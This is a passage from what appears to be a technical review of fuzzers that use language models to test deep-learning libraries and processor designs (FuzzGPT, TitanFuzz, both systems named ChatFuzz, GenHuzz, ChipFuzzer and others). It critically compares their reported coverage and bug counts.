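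On the 50-function sample, adding descriptions to the few-shot prompt raised the number of different functions the programs called from 377 to 428 and increased line coverage. The share of valid programs fell from 28% to 22%, probably because the programs tried more edge cases that raise exceptions. With fine-tuning, the descriptions instead raised the share of valid programs from 16% to 22%, while coverage grew by less than 1%. Deng and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the whole collection is better at choosing a kind of bug that makes sense for the function. The evidence that descriptions help reach more code is therefore much stronger for the few-shot variant.

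### Validity against unusualness

Deng and colleagues ran the three variants on the same library versions and functions they had used for TitanFuzz. The totals below exclude duplicates.

| Library | Variant | Programs | Valid programs | Share valid | Lines covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Few-shot (FS) | 154,904 | 42,496 | 27.43% | 35,426 |
| PyTorch | Zero-shot (ZS) | 132,111 | 7,809 | 5.91% | 38,284 |
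| PyTorch | Fine-tuned (FT) | 112,765 | 31,225 | 27.69% | 36,463 |
| TensorFlow | Few-shot (FS) | 310,483 | 54,058 | 17.41% | 146,487 |
| TensorFlow | Zero-shot (ZS) | 233,887 | 4,650 | 1.99% | 126,193 |
| TensorFlow | Fine-tuned (FT) | 253,216 | 31,105 | 12.28% | 125,832 |

On PyTorch, the zero-shot variant produced fewer than a fifth as many valid programs as the few-shot variant but covered 8% more lines. An odd beginning makes a program harder to finish correctly, but it can also lead to parts of the library that ordinary code doesn't use. Some of the coverage may come from the old code at the beginning, which people wrote because it did something strange.

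The definition of validity also contributes to this result, because a program that raises an exception on its last line counts as invalid even though it may already have run a good deal of library code. Errors can also add coverage by triggering error-handling code, as with Learn&Fuzz's PDF files. In a separate test of the zero-shot variant, Codex wrote more valid programs than the CodeGen models but covered less code than the largest of them. Deng and colleagues suggest that Codex's programs may have missed some of the error-handling code because more of them were valid.

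Lower validity does not always mean higher coverage, though. On TensorFlow, the few-shot variant produced the most valid programs and also covered the most lines, 16% more than the zero-shot variant. The likely reason is that the collection's 633 old snippets provide little variety for 3,316 functions. The fine-tuned model had six times the zero-shot variant's validity rate on TensorFlow but covered slightly fewer lines.

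Steering the model towards unusual code lowers the share of valid programs. In TitanFuzz, 59% of Codex's unique PyTorch programs were valid, compared with 27% in FuzzGPT's few-shot variant, although FuzzGPT's higher temperature probably explains part of the drop. FuzzGPT's programs still covered more code. TitanFuzz covered 23,823 lines of PyTorch and 107,685 lines of TensorFlow, and FuzzGPT's best variant on each library covered 61% and 36% more, respectively. FuzzGPT also generated four times as many programs per function with Codex, but it still covered more code when limited to TitanFuzz's 25.

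### Crashes

Deng and colleagues compared the crashes each tool found in PyTorch, leaving out wrong results because they are harder to count. TitanFuzz found six distinct crashes, and FuzzGPT's few-shot variant found 2.5 times as many. FuzzGPT's three variants together found 19, including 14 that TitanFuzz missed. TitanFuzz found one that all three variants missed.

These numbers are small, and the combined figure adds up the output of three separate runs. But Deng and colleagues counted carefully. They explain in the published version that they traced each crash to its cause, merged crashes with the same cause, and counted only those that developers had confirmed as real and distinct bugs.

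### Bugs, and a check on gradients

For the main bug search, Deng and colleagues ran programs from the few-shot variant on the latest development versions of both libraries. They added a third oracle, which checks gradients, to TitanFuzz's two.

A gradient measures how much a function's output changes when its input changes slightly. Deep-learning libraries need gradients to train neural networks, and usually calculate them by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each step of a program. This can run backwards from the output or forwards from the input, and both directions should give the same answer. A third method, numerical differentiation, changes the input by a tiny amount and measures the effect. For the function *x*² at *x* = 3, the exact gradient is 6. Increasing *x* by 0.001 raises the output by 0.006001, which gives an estimate of 6.001. The oracle flags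 a possible bug if the methods disagree by more than small errors like this one.

FuzzGPT detected 76 bugs, 43 in PyTorch and 33 in TensorFlow. Developers confirmed 61 and rejected 9, usually over numerical precision or efficiency. They had not yet decided on the other 6. Of the confirmed bugs, 12 were already known. The 49 new ones were 25 crashes and 24 inconsistent results. Developers classed 11 of the new bugs as high priority or as security vulnerabilities, and had fixed 6 of the 49 by the time the paper appeared.

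Automatic differentiation was involved in 30 of the 49 new bugs, so a direct comparison with TitanFuzz's earlier results would have attributed the effect of a better oracle to FuzzGPT's programs. Deng and colleagues therefore ran TitanFuzz with all three oracles, and it found only 11 of the 49. They also reran the old bug programs with the same oracles, which exposed 2 of the 49. So at least 36 of the new bugs were found by neither method, which is good evidence that the model did more than repeat the old programs. However, the comparison covers only bugs that FuzzGPT found, so it doesn't show how many TitanFuzz might have found that FuzzGPT missed.

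FuzzGPT found one of the new bugs with a program close to an old one. PyTorch's `PixelShuffle` rearranges the numbers in a tensor to turn several small image layers into a larger image. Its input normally has four dimensions, the last of which is the image's width. FuzzGPT's program used a tensor whose last dimension had length zero, so it contained no numbers, and then tried to compute the gradient. PyTorch crashed with a floating-point exception, an arithmetic fault such as division by zero. `PixelShuffle` is common in image processing, and the developers gave the bug high priority and fixed it immediately.

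Deng and colleagues say the model learned from an old bug in the prompt that zero-length dimensions can cause crashes. The title of the bug report they cite describes a floating-point exception in `PixelShuffle` itself, on an input with zero-length dimensions. The model therefore reused a known trick on the same function rather than applying it to an unrelated one, and only the gradient calculation was new. The bug it found was real, but the example is weaker evidence of invention than it first appears.

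The paper appeared at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in April 2024, and its published abstract has the same main counts as before, with 76 bugs, of which 49 were new and 11 had high priority or affected security. The conference programme's abstract for *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Generators* gives 48 new bugs and uses the name AtlasFuzz for the system, as do some later papers.

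### Later fuzzers that draw on past bugs

FuzzGPT needs a library with a long record of bugs, which a new library does not have. In *The Seeds of the FUTURE Sprout from History*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) address this with FUTURE, a tool that converts old programs that triggered bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow into programs for three newer libraries: Apple's MLX, Huawei's MindSpore, and OneFlow. To teach an open model the new libraries, they had it write pairs of programs that perform the same operation in an old library and a new one, then fine-tuned it on these pairs. The model also writes fresh programs for the new libraries, and FUTURE compares results between CPU and GPU and between the old and new library.

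FUTURE found 148 bugs. The paper's abstract describes 142 of them as previously unknown, but its results table lists 137, along with 6 known bugs and 5 that developers declined to fix. The 142 apparently includes those 5. Old bugs contributed less than the title might suggest. Conversion accounted for 45 of the 148 bugs, and only 156 of the 1,530 converted programs (10.2%) reproduced the original behaviour in a new library.

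Of those 45 bugs, 21 came from just 43 of the 1,530 programs, all taken from PyTorch reports labelled as involving NaN or infinite values. The 1,000 TensorFlow programs led to 8. The choice of old bugs may matter more than their number, at least when a fuzzer uses bugs from one library to test another. FuzzGPT picks its examples at random, so it doesn't favour the more productive ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Fix Is My Exploit*, doubt that past bugs are the best source of unusual inputs. They argue that a collection of past bugs contains only what people happened to report, and that much of the code in a report has nothing to do with the bug. Their tool, DFuzz, takes its edge cases from the library's source code, where developers write checks to reject inputs that a function can't handle. GPT-3.5 restates each check as a general condition, such as "the tensor contains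 complex numbers". DFuzz then tries values that meet that condition on other functions that accept the same type of input. For example, the in-place version of PyTorch's absolute-value function rejects complex numbers. `torch.all`, which tests whether every value in a tensor is true, had no such check and gave different results for complex numbers on CPU and GPU.

DFuzz obtained 132 edge cases from PyTorch's code and used them to find 10 bugs in PyTorch and 27 in TensorFlow. Of these 37 bugs, 24 already existed in the library versions on which Deng and colleagues had compared TitanFuzz and FuzzGPT. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the earlier tools missed these 24, because developers would otherwise have fixed them. This inference is not safe, because developers had fixed only 6 of FuzzGPT's 49 new bugs when its paper appeared. Searches of community forums for earlier reports of the same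 bugs make the conclusion more plausible, but DFuzz and FuzzGPT were never run side by side.

Kunpeng Zhang, the lead author of the DFuzz paper, returned to past bugs in 2026 with TransFuzz, the tool that writes a separate check for each test. Zhang and colleagues criticize FuzzGPT for pairing old bugs with new functions at random. They also argue that a model that sees raw bug code tends to copy its surface details without the underlying cause. For instance, 0 might trigger a bug in one function, while the equivalent edge case in another is −1.

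TransFuzz therefore has a model analyse the old bug before writing a new program. The model reads the bug report and its fix, then writes down the faulty function, the conditions that trigger the bug and a way to detect it. TransFuzz ranks the library's other functions by how closely a description of what each one does matches the faulty function's description. For each function, a model adapts the trigger conditions and the detection method. TransFuzz tests the functions in batches of ten and stops when a batch exposes nothing new.

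Zhang and colleagues applied this method to 7,466 past PyTorch issues. TransFuzz found 79 previously unknown bugs, of which 56 were in PyTorch, 19 in MindSpore and 4 in TensorFlow. The bugs that PyTorch patterns revealed in the other two libraries were mainly crashes. The model calls for the PyTorch run cost $89. The checks are the weak point, because a model can carry over an assumption that doesn't hold for the new function. For example, a check that swapping the inputs leaves the result unchanged is correct for multiplication but would raise a false alarm for the remainder after division. TransFuzz uses a model to look for such mistakes before it reports a bug, but 28.58% of its reports of bugs without a crash were still false.

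The two groups' evidence on whether matching helps is mixed. Deng and colleagues found that choosing few-shot examples at random worked about as well as choosing ones whose functions resembled the one under test. Zhang and colleagues compared 100 old PyTorch bugs in pairs and found that bugs in similar functions with similar triggers also tended to need similar checks, with a correlation of 0.56. All three descriptions of a bug came from the same report, though, so shared wording may account for part of the correlation. Increasing TransFuzz's batches from 10 functions to 15 required 50% more tests but exposed only 21 crashes instead of 20, which suggests that most of the crashes a pattern can expose are in the functions most similar to the original.

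A direct comparison with FuzzGPT could help settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues left FuzzGPT out, saying it is not open-source, although Deng and colleagues' paper links to a public repository. *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023), which introduces the fuzzer Orion, mentions a replication package that requires PyTorch 1.12.1 and reports errors with other library versions. Its comparison relies on the bugs that Deng and colleagues had published, and the DFuzz paper reuses FuzzGPT's published coverage, so neither tests FuzzGPT's results independently.

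## What do the two systems called ChatFuzz do, and how well do they work?

Two unrelated fuzzers share the name ChatFuzz. Hu and colleagues built one in 2023 to help AFL++ test software that reads structured text. It asks an OpenAI model for variations on files AFL++ has already kept. The other, presented in *Beyond Random Inputs* (Rostami, Chilese and colleagues, 2024), is a fuzzer for processor designs that trains a small model to write machine code.

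### Adding a language model to AFL++

Hu and colleagues left AFL++'s greybox loop as it was and added a second source of inputs, the chat mutator, which works like this:

1. The chat mutator picks a random seed from AFL++'s queue.
2. It sends the seed to the model and asks for another file in the same format.
3. It requests 20 variations at a time and stores them in a separate queue.
4. AFL++ regularly checks that queue and copies any file that reaches a new edge into its own.

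AFL++ keeps mutating bytes and can mutate the model's files too, so the two methods can build on each other. In one example, the sample was a small XML document with tags such as `clean` and `dirty`, and the model returned an XML list of novels by F. Scott Fitzgerald and Jane Austen. It used entirely new tags, and each opening tag had a matching closing tag.

The main constraint is time, since AFL++ can produce and run many mutants while it waits for one reply from the model. To keep most replies under five seconds, Hu and colleagues limited each file to 256 tokens, which cuts some files off and breaks them. The XML sample in their speed tests was 450 tokens long, so the model could not have returned a complete file of that length.

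They compared a chat model, `gpt-3.5-turbo`, with a completion model, `text-curie-001`. The chat model wrote better files, with fewer duplicates and a higher share of valid ones for three of the four programs tested. The completion model wrote between 16 and 99 times as many files in two hours, and these covered more code. The rest of the paper shows that the one sentence naming the chat model as the winner is a slip.

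The completion model was faster than the chat model but more expensive. According to the paper, it cost $0.0020 per 1,000 tokens, ten times as much as the chat model, and used far more tokens per hour. Whether the extra coverage was worth the money depends on the tester's budget, and the paper doesn't report what the experiments cost.

The choice of temperature was a compromise between duplicate and invalid files. At low temperatures, the models often returned the sample almost unchanged, which led to duplicates. But duplicates increased again above 1.25 when the completion model wrote JSON and XML, because it produced many fragments of only a few bytes, which are often identical.

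Hu and colleagues also removed the format's name from the prompt to test whether the model could identify the format from the sample. They report that coverage fell by 8.5% on average with the completion model and rose by 0.5% with the chat model. However, the paper lists identical edge counts for both models on all four programs in this test. Two different models are very unlikely to produce such a match, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. The two models' edge counts also match in the test without a sample file.

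### Eight hours on twelve programs

For the main comparison, Hu and colleagues looked at 45 programs from three standard collections and chose the 12 for which a text model could write realistic inputs. Most of the others read images, audio, video or other binary formats. The team ran AFL++ for eight hours on each of the 12, with and without the completion model. The last column below shows the share of AFL++'s final queue that came directly from the model.

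| Program | Input | Edges, AFL++ | Edges, ChatFuzz | Change | Seeds from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mujs | JavaScript | 9,149 | 16,171 | +76.75% | 32.06% |
| xml | XML | 7,687 | 9,555 | +24.30% | 14.19% |
| ossfuzz | SQL | 28,880 | 32,751 | +13.40% | 36.09% |
| md5sum | MD5 checksums | 482 | 525 | +8.92% | 2.28% |
| curl | HTTP responses | 13,476 | 13,761 | +2.11% | 0% |
| lua | Lua | 15,213 | 15,530 | +2.08% | 34.40% |
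| php | PHP | 22,083 | 22,507 | +1.92% | 10.51% |
| jq | JSON | 4,045 | 4,109 | +1.58% | 18.75% |
| jsoncpp | JSON | 1,236 | 1,248 | +0.97% | 0.38% |
| cflow | C | 2,499 | 2,513 | +0.56% | 2.28% |
| base64 | Base64 text | 368 | 368 | 0% | 2.26% |
| openssl | Certificates | 18,000 | 17,976 | −0.13% | 0% |

The mean coverage gain is 11.04%, but the median is only 2.0%. Three programs account for most of the mean, and without mujs alone it would be 5.1%. The paper's abstract wrongly gives the coverage gain as 12.77%, which is the average of the last column in the results table, the share of seeds from the model.

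Even the median may overstate the usual benefit. For curl, AFL++ imported no files from the model, yet it covered 2.11% more edges than in the run without ChatFuzz, presumably because fuzzing is random. That difference is as large as the median gain, so the small improvements on lua, php, jq and the programs below them could also be due to chance. The paper gives one figure per program and doesn't report how much repeated runs vary.

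The share of seeds that come from the model is a poor guide to how much the model helps. On lua, the model supplied 34% of the queue, but coverage rose by only 2.08%. AFL++ imports a file if it reaches an edge that AFL++ has not yet reached, and AFL++ might have found many of those edges itself an hour later. A small share of seeds can also add a lot of coverage, because AFL++ can turn one imported file into many useful mutants. On md5sum, a single check seems to have made the difference, since each of the four versions of ChatFuzz that Hu and colleagues tested covered either 482 edges, the same as AFL++, or 525.

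A separate experiment helps explain why the gains differ so much. Hu and colleagues ran the completion model for eight hours without AFL++'s mutations, keeping only files that reached new edges. On mujs, the model alone covered 13,763 edges, about 50% more than AFL++, and the two combined covered 16,171. On jq, the model covered 4,043 edges and AFL++ covered 4,045, but together they reached only 4,109. The model added little on jq because it and AFL++ had reached nearly the same code.

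The mujs result also depends on AFL++'s starting seeds, which the paper does not describe. If those seeds had been as good as the ones Hodován and Kiss used for JerryScript, the gain might have been much smaller.

The choice of model mattered less in the full system than in the tests without AFL++. With the chat model, the mean gain was 7.61% instead of 11.04%, but mujs accounts for most of that gap too. Without mujs, the means are 4.3% and 5.1%.

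ChatFuzz's bug results are weak. Hu and colleagues counted bugs in six of the programs. In cflow, which analyses C code, AFL++ found two bugs and ChatFuzz found three. In base64, AFL++ found five and ChatFuzz found none. Neither found any in the other four, including mujs, where 77% more coverage produced no bugs in eight hours. One extra bug is therefore the only support for the abstract's claim that ChatFuzz matches or beats AFL++ at finding vulnerabilities in programs with explicit syntax rules.

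One variant, which prompted the chat model without naming the input format, found 12 bugs in a single program. That program was md5sum according to the paper's text, but base64 according to its table. The coverage results fit the table better, because this variant reached four more edges than AFL++ in base64 and the same number in md5sum. The 12 bugs were artificial, since both programs come from LAVA-M, a benchmark of programs with deliberately added bugs.

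### Teaching a model machine code

Processor designers describe a chip in code long before it is made, and a simulator can run that code as if it were the finished chip. Testing at this stage matters because flaws in a manufactured chip are very expensive to fix. The inputs are short machine-code programs, and the oracle is differential testing. The fuzzer runs each program on the simulated design and on a reference simulator that follows the official specification, then compares how each instruction changed memory and the registers, the processor's own small stores of data.

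Rostami and colleagues trained a model for ChatFuzz to write connected sequences of instructions like those in real software, which loads a value, calculates with it and then branches depending on the result. They expected these sequences to reach deeper parts of a processor than random programs, in which an instruction usually has nothing to do with the one before it. The team tested RocketCore and BOOM, two open-source processors for RISC-V, an open instruction set. They compared ChatFuzz with TheHuzz, a conventional fuzzer that starts from random valid instructions and mutates the ones that increase coverage.

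The model is a GPT-2 variant trained in three stages. In the first, it learns to continue pieces of real machine code. The team compiled the Linux kernel and split the result into functions, which gave them about 500,000 samples. The instructions within each function are related because each function does one job.

After this stage, the model still writes many illegal instructions. The second stage reduces them with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces something, receives a score and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring output more likely. The model sees the first two to five instructions of a sample and completes the program. A disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions, then counts the illegal ones. The score is

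reward = *N* − 5 × *Invalid*

where *N* is the number of instructions the model wrote and *Invalid* is the number of illegal ones. A program with 20 instructions, 3 of them illegal, scores 20 − 15 = 5. With 4 illegal instructions it scores 0, and with 5 it scores −5, so the reward turns negative once more than a fifth of the program is illegal. Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a second neural network as the scorer. Rostami and colleagues preferred a disassembler because its verdict is certain.

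In the third stage, the score comes from coverage. A simulator runs each program on the processor design, and the reward depends on how many conditions the program covers by itself, how many of those are new, and how many all programs have covered so far. Programs that add no new coverage receive a negative reward. The inputs are not zero-shot, because the model has learned from the target's responses.

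### ChatFuzz against TheHuzz

ChatFuzz reached 74.96% condition coverage on RocketCore after 1,800 tests, compared with 67.4% for TheHuzz. After 199,000 tests, the figures were 79.14% and 76.7%. The lead shrank from 7.6 to 2.4 percentage points, so the model's main advantage was a faster start.

Rostami and colleagues emphasise this speed, reporting that ChatFuzz took 52 minutes to reach about 75% coverage and that TheHuzz took about 30 hours, or 34.6 times as long. These times are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which gives the length of every experiment as 24 hours. If ChatFuzz ran its first 1,800 tests in 52 minutes, it would also have needed about four days to run 199,000 at that rate.

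The 52 minutes also appear to leave out the training. Its third stage used 51,200 samples in up to 15 passes, which could mean as many as 768,000 simulated programs, nearly four times the number in the longer comparison. TheHuzz needs no such training. A company that tests the same processor repeatedly could spread the training time over many runs, but for a single run it might well cancel out the time saved.

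ChatFuzz did even better on BOOM, reaching 97.02% coverage in 49 minutes, but the paper gives no result for TheHuzz on that processor. High coverage seems easier to reach on BOOM. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *When Fuzzing Meets Understanding* that TheHuzz needed 23,005 tests to cover 90% of BOOM's conditions and 17,126 to cover 75% of RocketCore's. *SoK*, a review of hardware fuzzing by Murali, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), lists ChatFuzz's 97.02% alongside the 75% that TheHuzz reached in 30 hours, but the two figures come from different processors.

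The oracle produced 5,866 mismatches between RocketCore and the reference simulator. Automatic filtering reduced these to just over 100 distinct ones, which the team examined by hand. They found all the bugs TheHuzz had reported and two new ones, neither of which is very serious.

One of the new bugs involves programs that change their own instructions in memory. RISC-V requires such a program to execute an instruction called `FENCE.I` before running the changed code, because the processor may still hold an old copy. ChatFuzz wrote a program without this instruction, and RocketCore behaved differently from the reference simulator. Rostami and colleagues class this as a vulnerability, but the specification makes the software responsible for using `FENCE.I`, so it is debatable whether the processor was at fault. TheHuzz had already found that another processor, CVA6, failed to detect the same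 kind of violation.

The other new bug is in RocketCore's tracing component, which records what the processor does. The component failed to log the results of multiplication and division, although the processor calculated them correctly. Rostami and colleagues say this may have no security consequences of its own, but a faulty log could hide other bugs from a fuzzer that relies on it.

Outsiders cannot easily check these results. Wang and colleagues left ChatFuzz out of their comparison because its code is not public. Murali and colleagues note that TheHuzz's code is not public either, so other teams have had to rebuild it from its published description, with very different results. The original needed about 1.8 million tests to expose one bug in CVA6, while a rebuilt version needed 93. Rostami's team includes several of TheHuzz's creators, so their baseline is probably sound, but a lead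 of 2.4 points is small compared with the differences between versions of TheHuzz.

### Smaller models and more feedback

Some of the same researchers have since built two successors. In *GenHuzz*, Wu, Rostami and colleagues (2025) criticise ChatFuzz for adapting a model designed for human language. RISC-V assembly, the readable form of machine code, needs only about 500 instruction names and operands, so they built a model with 12 million parameters that treats each one as a single token. They trained it on five million random instructions, which took about an hour on one graphics processor.

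GenHuzz continues to learn while it fuzzes. Each token receives a reward of 0.1 if its instruction is legal and a penalty of 0.7 if it is illegal. Instructions that run also receive a reward for coverage, with a bonus of 0.4 if the program sets a new coverage record.

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to repeat what worked, but a test is of little further use once the processor has run it. GenHuzz therefore restores the model's original weights whenever coverage stops growing. Without these resets, coverage levelled off early. When Wu and colleagues removed the bonus and the scores for legal and illegal instructions, the model wrote more broken and repetitive programs. *SimFuzz (2026)*, which introduces a mutation-based processor fuzzer, argues more broadly that generative fuzzers can reach high coverage but produce many redundant tests and still miss some corner cases.

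On RocketCore, GenHuzz matched the condition coverage of ChatFuzz and TheHuzz with 1% as many tests. This doesn't translate directly into a 100-fold speedup, because the time per test also differs. A GenHuzz test took 4.46 seconds on an ordinary processor and 1.58 seconds with a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for TheHuzz. GenHuzz also splits a program of *N* instructions into *N* tests, each one instruction longer than the last, so that it can score every instruction. It is unclear from the paper whether its test counts include all of these.

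The bugs are better evidence of progress. GenHuzz found ten new flaws in RocketCore, BOOM and CVA6, or eight if the two shared by RocketCore and BOOM are counted once each. Five of the ten have severity scores of at least 7.3 out of 10. The worst flaw made CVA6 switch off protection for a region of memory when software requested a protection mode that the processor did not support. Exposing such a flaw takes several related instructions in the right order, which random generation rarely produces.

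The other successor, *GoldenFuzz* (Wu, Rostami and colleagues, 2025), tries to reduce the time spent on simulation. A test took 1.36 seconds on average on the simulated processor but 0.004 seconds on Spike, the reference simulator that ChatFuzz and GenHuzz use only as an oracle. GoldenFuzz first uses Spike to train its model to write programs that run without errors. It then moves to the processor design and starts measuring coverage.

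GoldenFuzz builds each test from five blocks of six instructions, and the model proposes several continuations after each block. A continuation earns 0.1 for every coverage point that the previous block already reached and up to 1 for every other point. The exact value depends on *f*, the number of times other tests have reached the point:

value = max(1 − 0.00001 × *f*, 0.1)

A point that no other test has reached is worth 1. After 50,000 visits it is worth 0.5, and after 90,000 it stays at 0.1. GoldenFuzz then pairs high-scoring continuations with low-scoring ones and trains the model to prefer the former. This uses failed tests, which conventional fuzzers throw away.

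GoldenFuzz achieved higher coverage than ChatFuzz on all three processors, except for a tie on one measure for RocketCore. Training on Spike first also led to higher coverage than starting directly on the processor. Wu and colleagues did not compare GoldenFuzz with its immediate predecessor, GenHuzz, so it is unclear how much GoldenFuzz improves on it.

Wu and colleagues report five new flaws in CVA6, but three concern the same two control bits, and the team recognised one of the three only while discussing the others with CVA6's developers. GoldenFuzz also found two flaws in extensions to a commercial processor, the BA51-H, whose details are confidential. These findings suggest that the method works beyond open-source research designs. To limit misuse, the team shares the code only on request, with academic researchers and hardware manufacturers.

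Huo, Gao and colleagues (2025) do not use reinforcement learning in *Lyra*. They ran a conventional fuzzer and recorded its instructions and the coverage at each point. They then spent 58 minutes training a 125-million-parameter model to predict the next instruction from 22 numbers describing the current coverage. A filter repairs or removes illegal instructions. Both the processor design and the reference simulator run on a reconfigurable chip instead of in slow software.

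Lyra reached up to 1.27 times the coverage of software fuzzers and was between 107 and 3,343 times faster. Most of the speed probably comes from the hardware, so it is weak evidence of how good the model is. Huo and colleagues also criticise ChatFuzz for depending on closed-source models, but GPT-2 is openly available. Other researchers do, however, lack ChatFuzz's own code.

### General models that read the design

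These processor fuzzers all train small, specialised models. Wang and colleagues took a different approach with ChipFuzzer, which uses general models such as GPT-5.3 and shows them the relevant parts of the processor's source code. It works as follows:

1. ChipFuzzer selects a piece of the design that no test has reached.
2. It searches earlier tests for the one that came closest. If the path to the target has ten steps and a test followed eight of them, that test scores 0.8.
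3. The model compares the two paths and lists what is missing, such as a value in a register or a particular event.
4. The model rewrites the old test to supply it.
5. If the new test does not compile or still misses the target, the model gets up to five attempts to fix each kind of problem.

In one example, the target code runs only when a small cache is full and the processor has chosen slot 5 for replacement. A random program is unlikely to meet both conditions. The model identified the replacement rule from the code and inferred that the test had to access memory in a certain order.

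ChipFuzzer with GPT-5.3 reached 89.2% condition coverage on RocketCore in 24 hours, compared with 80.06% for BMCFuzz, the best conventional fuzzer in the study. It reached 86.7% with Gemini 3 and 84.1% with DeepSeek-V3. The guidance mattered far more than the choice of model. Without the guidance, ChipFuzzer reached 61.4%, less than all three conventional fuzzers, including TheHuzz at 72.21%.

ChipFuzzer is slower than the conventional fuzzers at first because it has to wait for the model. It overtakes them once they have covered the easy parts of the design and stopped making progress. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a conventional fuzzer and switching to ChipFuzzer when coverage levels off.

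Like FuzzGPT, ChipFuzzer draws on past bugs. Wang and colleagues collected 128 bug fixes from RISC-V projects and used them to identify parts of a design where mistakes are common, such as caches. They then used 90 bugs that an automatic tool had inserted into three processors to test whether this helps.

| Method | Bugs found out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Model without guidance | 0 |
| Model with coverage guidance | 5 |
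| Model with past bugs | 35 |
| Model with both | 55 |
| TheHuzz | 33 |
| Cascade | 36 |
| BMCFuzz | 36 |

The version guided only by coverage covered 88.1% of RocketCore's conditions, far more than any of the conventional fuzzers, but found 5 of the 90 bugs. TheHuzz found 33 of them with much lower coverage, perhaps because it ran many more tests and so reached the same code with a wider range of values.

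## How much coverage do zero-shot inputs add?

This question can mean whether zero-shot inputs cover more code in total than an older tool, or whether they reach code that the older tool misses. The second matters more to someone who already runs that tool. The question can also mean whether zero-shot inputs cover as much code as inputs that a model writes with examples or feedback, both of which take effort to collect. The answers can differ. A set of zero-shot programs could cover more code than every older fuzzer and still be a poor use of the model, because the same model might have covered much more after seeing a few examples.

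### Where TitanFuzz's gain came from

TitanFuzz's programs start as zero-shot inputs from Codex, and Deng and colleagues measured their coverage before InCoder changed them. They compared it with the coverage of DeepREL, which could call more functions than any other earlier tool in their study. DeepREL starts from working calls in open-source code and tries the same inputs on related functions.

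| Inputs | PyTorch lines | Hours | TensorFlow lines | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepREL | 15,794 | 5.1 | 82,592 | 9.3 |
| Codex's programs, DeepREL's functions only | 18,447 | 3.4 | 89,048 | 4.9 |
| Codex's programs, all functions | 22,584 | 5.1 | 103,054 | 11.9 |
| Full TitanFuzz, with InCoder's mutations | 23,823 | 9.9 | 107,685 | 21.1 |

For PyTorch, the full system covered 8,029 more lines than DeepREL, a gain of 51%. Subtracting each row from the next shows where those lines came from:

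- 2,653 lines (33%) came from Codex's programs for functions that DeepREL also covered.
- 4,137 lines (52%) came from programs for functions that DeepREL did not cover.
- 1,239 lines (15%) came from InCoder's mutations.

For TensorFlow, the gain was 25,093 lines, or 30%, and the corresponding shares were 26%, 56% and 18%.

More than half of the gain therefore came from testing more functions. On the functions that DeepREL also covered, Codex's programs reached 17% more lines of PyTorch and 8% more of TensorFlow. These figures are better evidence of the quality of the zero-shot programs as tests than the overall gains of 51% and 30%. The programs also took only about two-thirds as long as DeepREL for PyTorch and half as long for TensorFlow.

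The wider reach is still an advantage. DeepREL can test a function only if it has a working call to that function or a related one, whereas Codex needs only the signature. But calling more functions does not always add much coverage. In the FuzzGPT paper by Deng and colleagues, FreeFuzz called 468 PyTorch functions and DeepREL called 1,071, yet DeepREL covered only 106 more lines. DeepREL finds its additional functions through their similarity to ones it can already call, so they probably run much of the same code. TitanFuzz called only 258 more functions than DeepREL, but extending Codex's programs to all functions added thousands of covered lines.

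The shares also depend on the order of the steps. InCoder's mutations might have had a larger share if Deng and colleagues had added them before the new functions, when more code was still uncovered.

The mutations nearly doubled the running time and increased the number of lines covered by about 5%, but 43 of the 53 confirmed bugs appeared only after mutation.

More time would not have helped DeepREL much. In runs of one minute per function, its coverage hardly grew after the first 10 to 20 seconds, while TitanFuzz was still reaching new lines after 50 seconds. That late growth came from InCoder's mutations, since Codex writes its 25 programs before they begin.

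### Code that DeepREL missed

On DeepREL's functions, Codex's programs covered 2,653 more lines of PyTorch than DeepREL did, so they must have reached at least 2,653 lines that DeepREL missed. The true number could be higher, because the totals don't directly show how much the two tools' coverage overlaps. If Codex's programs missed 1,000 of the lines DeepREL reached, they must have reached 3,653 that DeepREL missed. For the full system, the minimum is 8,029 lines. Subtracting the totals also removes the lines that run merely because a program imports the library.

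This calculation shows that a DeepREL user would gain a good deal of coverage from TitanFuzz, but not whether a TitanFuzz user would gain any from DeepREL. The bug results have the same limitation. Deng and colleagues checked whether the older tools could find TitanFuzz's bugs, but not how many of DeepREL's bugs TitanFuzz missed.

### Adding examples of past bugs

FuzzGPT allows a comparison between programs that Codex wrote with and without examples of past bugs. Deng and colleagues limited its few-shot variant to 25 programs per function, the number Codex writes for TitanFuzz without examples and before any mutation. Both sets came from the same version of Codex and tested the same versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow. With the examples, coverage rose by 43% for PyTorch, from 22,584 lines to 32,305, and by 26% for TensorFlow, from 103,054 lines to 130,312.

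The programs with examples called fewer functions, 1,296 instead of 1,329 for PyTorch and 1,937 instead of 2,215 for TensorFlow. So this gain, unlike most of TitanFuzz's gain over DeepREL, does not seem to come from testing more functions. However, these counts include only functions that a valid program called, and programs that failed may have run code in other functions.

The 43% measures the difference between two complete methods, so it doesn't show how much the examples contributed. FuzzGPT also used a higher temperature than TitanFuzz. Deng and colleagues chose TitanFuzz's temperature for a good balance between valid programs and functions called, not to maximise line coverage, so zero-shot programs might have covered more lines at a higher setting. In addition, only FuzzGPT's prompt has Codex describe a possible bug before writing the code.

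Deng and colleagues also varied the number of examples while keeping the rest of FuzzGPT's method fixed. On a sample of 50 PyTorch functions, the prompt without examples did by far the worst, in both coverage and valid programs. This is better evidence that examples help, but it probably exaggerates how much. The examples both show Codex the expected format and supply unusual code to imitate. Without them, the prompt contains little more than the function's name and a heading for the bug description. TitanFuzz's tests had shown how much Codex benefits from instructions to import the library and create suitable data first. A zero-shot prompt with those instructions would presumably have done better than FuzzGPT's prompt with its examples removed.

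Another test on the 50 functions compared two prompts that ask the model to complete a program. One contained only a description in words, and the other also contained the opening lines of an old program that had triggered a bug. Programs written from the description alone covered 22,917 lines, and those written with the old code covered 25,893, or 13% more. Coverage rose even though the old code reduced the share of valid programs from 10% to 7% and the number of functions called from 400 to 362. As in FuzzGPT's full runs, part of the extra coverage may come from the old code itself.

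### Asking for unusual programs

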